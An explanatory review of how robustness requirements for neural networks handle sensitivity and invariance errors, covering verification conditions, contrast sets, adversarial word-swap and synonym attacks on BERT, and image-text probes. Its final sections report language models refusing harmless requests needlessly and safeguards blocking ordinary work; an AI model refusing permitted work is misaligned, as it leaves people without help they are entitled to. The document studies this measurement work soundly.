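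The training method RAAT combines weaker perturbations near the boundary with a new penalty. RAAT makes two varied copies of an image, such as a shifted one and a flipped one, and perturbs both. The penalty pushes the network's prediction for a blend of the perturbed copies toward the same blend of its predictions for the unperturbed copies. This lets the network's probabilities change as the blend moves from one copy to the other, provided that the final label stays the same.

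In a related study, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the 10,000 hardest-to-learn images from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This raised robust accuracy but lowered standard accuracy.

Adversarially trained networks seem to memorize the hardest images instead of learning anything general from them. The network resisted attacks on up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images when Lee and colleagues included them in training, but on none when they left them out. A network adversarially trained on only the 10,000 hardest images had a robust accuracy of 8.7%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

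The labels of hard images are still useful. Ordinary training on only the hardest 10,000 images gave a standard accuracy of 77.6%, almost the same as the 78.5% from the easiest 10,000. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the hard images but softening their labels in proportion to each image's difficulty, for example by training the model toward 91% confidence in "cat" instead of 100%.

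The table shows how each change affected accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The networks and attacks differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Change in training | Dataset | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error and weaker smoothing (Pang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 86.0% → 88.6% | 60.7% → 61.0% |
| Squared error and weaker smoothing (Pang and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 59.2% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 31.1% |
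| RAAT (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% |
| RAAT (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 56.6% → 58.5% | 25.0% → 25.7% |
| Removing the hardest images (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% → 84.7% | 51.8% → 53.4% |

On a larger network, RAAT left standard accuracy almost unchanged on both datasets and raised robust accuracy by less than a point. RAAT and the study of hard images both use the network's behavior to measure how close an image is to the boundary or how difficult it is. An image near the network's boundary may be far from the correct boundary, in which case it should still get full protection.

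### Ignoring changes the network is unsure about

Verification tools need a condition that is either true or false for a given network. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, propose one that ignores uncertain answers. A classifier *f* has relaxed robustness at *x* if, for every *x′* within the budget,

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{confidence at } x' < \tau.$$

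Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its top label. In one example, a network was 86% confident that a CIFAR-10 image showed a horse. A perturbation of 16/255 changed the answer to "deer", but with only 24% confidence. No perturbation within the budget produced a different label with at least 80% confidence, so the network passed at that threshold, though it would have failed ordinary local robustness.

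The calculation of confidence uses exponentials, which most verification tools can't handle, so Afzal and colleagues replaced it with a comparison of scores. If the top score leads the second by less than

$$-\ln\!\left(\frac{100}{\tau} - 1\right),$$

confidence must be below τ percent. For τ = 80, the required lead is about 1.39. They add the comparison to the network as a few extra layers, so existing tools can check it. They tried this and related conditions on 8,870 test problems, with networks of up to 138 million parameters.

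One condition, stricter than local robustness, forbids a large drop in confidence even if the label stays the same, as when a network's confidence in "ship" fell from 96% to 22%. Near a correct boundary, this condition penalizes the same loss of confidence that SCORE encourages. Another condition requires only that the set of the two most probable labels stay the same, so the output may change from 7 to 9 if those were already the top two.

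Relaxed robustness depends on the network's confidence, not on the correct label. If the aircraft network from the earlier example confidently and correctly switched to "clear of conflict", the tool would still report a violation. A network whose confidence never reaches 80% would pass at any budget, and so would one that confidently gave the same output for every input. The condition is therefore useful only if the network tends to be uncertain where the correct label is uncertain.

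### Regions of unequal width

A ball allows every pixel to change by the same amount, so the most sensitive pixel limits all the others. In *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) give each pixel its own range and look for the largest region in which the network's label stays constant. In the example with a second number for brightness, such a region could be narrow in the direction that affects the label and wide in the brightness direction. The stiffness limits for humanoid robots also vary by direction.

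Their program, MaRVeL, proposes a region and passes it to a verification tool, which returns the points in the region where the top score has the smallest lead. MaRVeL uses these points to decide which ranges to widen, and it backs up if the region contains a change of label. On image and malware data, its regions were on average 5.1 times as wide as those from earlier methods. On a two-dimensional dataset, where the researchers could calculate the best region, MaRVeL's regions reached 93% of the best average width, while those from earlier methods reached at most 26%. MaRVeL took about 20 times as long as the earlier methods.

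These regions follow the network's boundary, which may be in the wrong place. If a digit classifier ignores the pixels where a pen stroke would turn a 1 into a 7, MaRVeL gives those pixels wide ranges, and the network looks robust. An engineer can find such mistakes by checking whether the widest ranges cover changes that should affect the output. To turn the regions into a requirement, the engineer has to choose the widths based on knowledge of the task.

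In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that balls around known examples are too restrictive to cover new inputs, so they use regions defined by the network's internal activity instead of by distance. Two inputs can be far apart and still belong to the same region, but the region again reflects what the network has learned.

### Rules about the direction of change

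An engineer may know which way an output should move without knowing where it should switch. A braking command, for example, should never decrease as an obstacle gets closer. This monotonicity rule allows the command to jump from 0 to 1 at any distance. A Lipschitz limit would forbid that jump but allow a small decrease in braking as the car approached the obstacle.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* describes how to check monotonicity for all possible inputs. The method runs two copies of the network on a pair of inputs and compares their outputs. But the printed formula leaves out the condition that the other inputs stay the same. Without that condition, the braking command could not depend on the car's speed, only on the distance.

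A useless system can easily satisfy monotonicity. For example, a car that never brakes obeys the rule because its braking command never decreases. An engineer can prevent this by adding fixed requirements, such as no braking beyond 25 metres and full braking within 20. The braking command must then rise between the two distances, but it can rise as steeply as necessary.

Such rules suit physical measurements, because people know the direction of their effect, but not individual pixels. Brightening a pixel can make one image look more like a 7 and another look less like one. The rules also fail where the right response reverses. As an obstacle moves from the car's left to its right, the best steering command switches from right to left, then to straight ahead once the obstacle is out of the car's path.

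### Declining to answer

Local robustness can't hold everywhere for a classifier that uses more than one label. In the interval example with a budget of 0.1, if every two inputs within 0.1 of each other must have the same label, then −1 and 1 must also have the same label, because 20 steps of 0.1 connect them. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* describes a way to avoid this problem by giving the classifier an extra output that means "not robust here". Two nearby inputs may have different labels if the classifier gives this output for at least one of them.

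If the correct label is the sign of the number, the two labels are separated by a band of inputs just over 0.1 wide, from about −0.05 to 0.05, for which the classifier gives the extra output. It therefore gives no label for 5% of inputs and labels the rest correctly.

This is enough if perturbations change the true input, but not if they falsify a measurement. If the true value is −0.04 and the sensor reads 0.06, the classifier wrongly answers "positive". To rule out such errors, it must decline whenever the reading is within 0.1 of the boundary, which covers 10% of inputs. An attacker can then force it to decline for any true value within 0.2 of the boundary, or 20% of inputs.

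Someone or something has to handle the declined cases. If a system processes 10,000 images a day and declines 10% of them, human review of those 1,000 images takes almost 17 hours at a minute each. A classifier that always declines also meets the requirement, so engineers need to set a minimum share of inputs for it to answer.

In a moving vehicle, the main drawback of handing control to the driver is delay, because the driver needs time to react. The controller must therefore hand over well before the decision is due, or have a safe action to take in the meantime, such as slowing down. Lamport's principle also applies to the decision to hand over, so the controller cannot be guaranteed to make that decision by any fixed deadline.

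### What each requirement needs and controls

Only the exact form of SCORE directly penalizes both kinds of error throughout the ball, and it requires the most knowledge.

| Requirement | Knowledge needed | Sensitivity errors | Invariance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball | One correct label and a budget | Forbids them within the ball | Forces them if the ball crosses the correct boundary |
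| SCORE, exact | True label probabilities throughout the ball | Penalizes them | Penalizes them |
| SCORE, practical proxy | One correct label and a budget | Penalizes them | Can still encourage them if training goes on too long |
| Radius for each example | The Bayes classifier, or distances between examples and a suitable *c* | Forbids them within each radius | Doesn't force them if the radius is right |
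| Weaker training near the boundary | The network's margins, or how hard each example is to learn | Penalizes them less near the boundary | Reduces the pressure toward them |
| Confidence threshold | Reliable confidence values | Forbids confident ones | Doesn't detect them |
| Regions of unequal width | Which input changes are irrelevant | Forbids them within the region | Forces them if the region crosses the correct boundary |
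| Monotonicity | The direction of the effect | Forbids changes in the wrong direction | Detects them only if combined with required outputs |
| Declining to answer | Roughly where the correct boundary lies, and a fallback | Replaces those near the boundary with declined cases | Does the same if the band covers the correct boundary |

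## Testing language and image-text models for both errors

Changing one word of a sentence can preserve its meaning or reverse it, so the size of an edit doesn't determine whether the right answer changes. Researchers who test language models therefore often choose edits individually instead of setting a perturbation budget. A paired test makes two small edits to the same input. One keeps the meaning, and a model that changes its answer makes a sensitivity error. The other changes the meaning and the right answer, and a model that keeps its original answer makes an invariance error.

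### Why the test needs both halves

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs playing, and a model must decide whether the caption "Two dogs are playing" is true. A harmless edit to the caption is "A pair of dogs is playing", and a meaningful edit is "Three dogs are playing". The table shows how four models would do on many such examples.

| Model | Keeps its answer after the harmless edit | Changes its answer after the meaningful edit | Does both |
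|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes its answer after any edit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for every caption | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Understands the caption | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always answers "true" gets a perfect score if the test uses only harmless edits, and a model that changes its answer every time gets one if the test uses only meaningful edits. Testers also have to check whether the answers are right, because a model that gave the opposite of every correct answer would score 100% even on a measure that combines both kinds of edit.

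### Contrast sets and altered questions

Language models can do well on ordinary tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. In one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in examples where the second sentence did follow. To expose such shortcuts, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes making several small edits to a test example, each of which usually changes the correct answer. One example has two photographs and a true caption about two similar chow dogs. The edited captions mention cats, three dogs or dogs of different colors, and are all false.

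A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every version correctly. If it judges 90% of captions correctly and its errors are independent, it passes a set of four only 66% of the time. On ten existing datasets, leading models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the original tests. Experts wrote the edits without using a model, so the tests didn't depend on one model's quirks. For many datasets, one person produced about 1,000 examples in roughly a week.

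In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues searched automatically for invariance errors. They tested a version of the language model BERT trained to answer questions about a passage or report that the passage has no answer. When asked what Fort Caroline's new name was after a Spanish attack, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

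The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the old answer became more probable. Swapping ordinary words succeeded on more than 60% of questions after a short search and on 95% after a long one. But when they checked 100 successful word swaps by hand, only 51% were valid. The other questions were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the same answer. The attack therefore found a real error for only about half of the questions. Name swaps were valid more often, at 84%. Training on altered questions made BERT much less vulnerable without reducing its accuracy on unaltered ones.

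### When fixing one error worsens the other

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested models for both errors on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack replaces words with synonyms to try to change the model's answer. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. The table gives the results for BERT.

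| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial, with synonyms | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced, with synonyms and antonyms | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |

SAFER, a method for certified robustness, gave the best protection against synonym substitutions but increased invariance errors. Adversarial training gave less protection but left invariance errors almost unchanged, so the conflict depends on the method and its strength.

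Balanced training adds a penalty based on the distance *d* between the model's internal representations of two texts:

$$\alpha\,d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\; m - d(x, x_{\text{ant}})\big).$$

The first term pulls the synonym version *x*<sub>syn</sub> toward the original text *x*. The second pushes the antonym version *x*<sub>ant</sub> away until it is at least *m* from the original. The constants α and β set the strength of each effect.

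The antonym figures overstate the errors, because an opposite word doesn't always change the correct answer. If a text states that the weather is great and that we should go out, it follows that we should go out, and this still follows when "great" is replaced with "bad". A model that keeps its answer is then right, but the attack counts as a success.

### A probe of image-text models

Image-text models such as CLIP score how closely a caption matches a photograph, which lets people search for pictures by description. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) pairs each image with two equivalent captions and a wrong one that closely resembles one of them. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measures the two errors separately, using 40,000 photographs with five human-written captions each. Harmless edits to the captions add phrases such as "a photo of", swap synonyms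 or rearrange the sentence, while meaningful edits replace one object, color or number with another from a short list.

Let *s*(*I*, *c*) be the similarity between an image *I* and its original caption *c*. With *c′* for a harmless edit and *c*† for a meaningful one, Lee's two main measures are the averages

$$\text{invariance error} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(I,c) - s(I,c')\big|,$$

$$\text{semantic sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[s(I,c) - s(I,c^{\dagger})\big].$$

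Lee's "invariance error" measures reactions to harmless edits, which are sensitivity errors despite the name. The table calls it the paraphrase shift. A third measure, the positive rate, is the share of meaningful edits for which the model scores the original caption higher than the false one. Random guessing would give a positive rate of 50%.

For a photograph of a cat on a bike, EVA02-CLIP scored the correct caption at 0.301 and a caption about a person on a bike at 0.210. A SigLIP model scored the false caption higher, at −0.007 compared with −0.079 for the correct one.

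| Model | Paraphrase shift | Semantic sensitivity | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| CLIP, large | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87.3% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.008 | 0.046 | 89.8% |
| OpenCLIP, huge | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP, large | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP, base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP, base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |
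| SigLIP, large, 384 pixels | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2, base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

The large SigLIP model was almost as steady under paraphrase as the largest OpenCLIP model, but it was barely better than chance at picking the true caption. A test that used only harmless edits would have given the two models about the same score.

EVA02-CLIP scored the true caption above the edited one for 95.6% of object changes, 86.9% of color changes and 76.5% of count changes. Some count edits may not make the caption false, since a picture of three dogs also shows two dogs. Lee also reports this breakdown for the smaller SigLIP model, which was near chance on all three. Combining a harmless edit with a meaningful one lowered the base CLIP model's positive rate from 86.6% to 74.7%, while EVA02-CLIP's stayed at about 90%.

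Lee suggests that CLIP's training helps because it ranks captions against one another, while SigLIP's scores each image-caption pair separately. But SigLIP models classify photographs well, so it is surprising that they can't tell a true caption from one that names the wrong object. A mistake in preparing the captions could produce the same pattern, and an independent replication would help rule that out.

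### Refusing the right requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A model should tell someone how to open the lock on their own shed, but perhaps not the lock on a neighbor's. A model that treats the two requests alike makes an invariance error. If it refuses both, it needlessly refuses the owner, and if it answers both, it may help a burglar. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a benchmark that includes safe requests and versions of them in which whatever made the request safe has been removed or changed.

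Models also make sensitivity errors. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that language models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Across eight models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for contradictory decisions within groups of harmless paraphrases. A model that refused every paraphrase would have no contradictions, so this test also needs requests that deserve refusal.

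The rates of the two errors can vary independently. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 downloadable models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%.

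Youden's *J* combines both errors in a single score. It is the refusal rate on requests that deserve refusal minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so it is 1 for perfect behavior and 0 for a model that always refuses or never does. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 19 models on 141 biology prompts. The prompts come in groups of three that request the same kind of work on a benign, a borderline and a dual-use protein. Work on a dual-use protein could also be used to cause harm.

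Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the best *J*, 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from standard templates rather than a judgment about each request.

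Training can reduce one error while increasing the other. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's rate of unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its rate of needless refusals rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous.

They then added pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic to the training data. The table shows the effect on new pairs. It also includes results from *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trained Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The two studies used different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable.

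| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, refusal training without pairs | 92% | 33% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal training with pairs | 88% | 4% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, original | 59% | 13% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after PsychoSafe training | 17% | 4% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, original with PsychoSafe instructions | 79% | 24% | 0.55 |

PsychoSafe training reduced needless refusals, but it also stopped the model from refusing most of the harmful requests. The results with paired data suggest that, at least within one topic, current training can teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, although *SSP-Bench* (2026) concludes that it cannot.

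Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests safely at a high rate and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Anthropic found that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Needless refusals still occur in ordinary use. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and clinicians' requests about patient care. Safeguards around a model can also block harmless work. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in a general capability index to an older model.

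### Which edits to test, and who decides what they mean

A paired test covers only the edits that someone chose. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a misplaced decision boundary but can't confirm a correct one, because nobody can label every input near an example. A model that fails 3% of all possible pairs has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 randomly chosen pairs. The chosen edits can also leave out whole types of change. Lee's edits never swap the roles in a sentence, so a model could do well on them without distinguishing "a dog chases a cat" from "a cat chases a dog".

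As with altered digits, people have to agree on whether an edit changed the correct answer. *RefusalBench* classifies proteins using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. One of its dual-use prompts is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might serve as an antidote, so experts could disagree about whether a model should refuse. Anonto and colleagues used software to judge paraphrases and accepted those with a similarity score of at least 0.60 out of 1, but sentences with different meanings can reach that score.

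Some choices have no agreed right answer. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens. Across all but the most variable fifth of rewordings, the payment at which GPT-5.6 Sol switched to the sure option didn't change, while Claude Opus 5's varied by up to 0.86 tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also "surprisingly insensitive" to details such as legal constraints, and treated different situations as the same arithmetic problem. The benchmark measures a model's attitude to risk but doesn't define the right one for each situation, so it can't be used to identify which of these unchanged choices are invariance errors.
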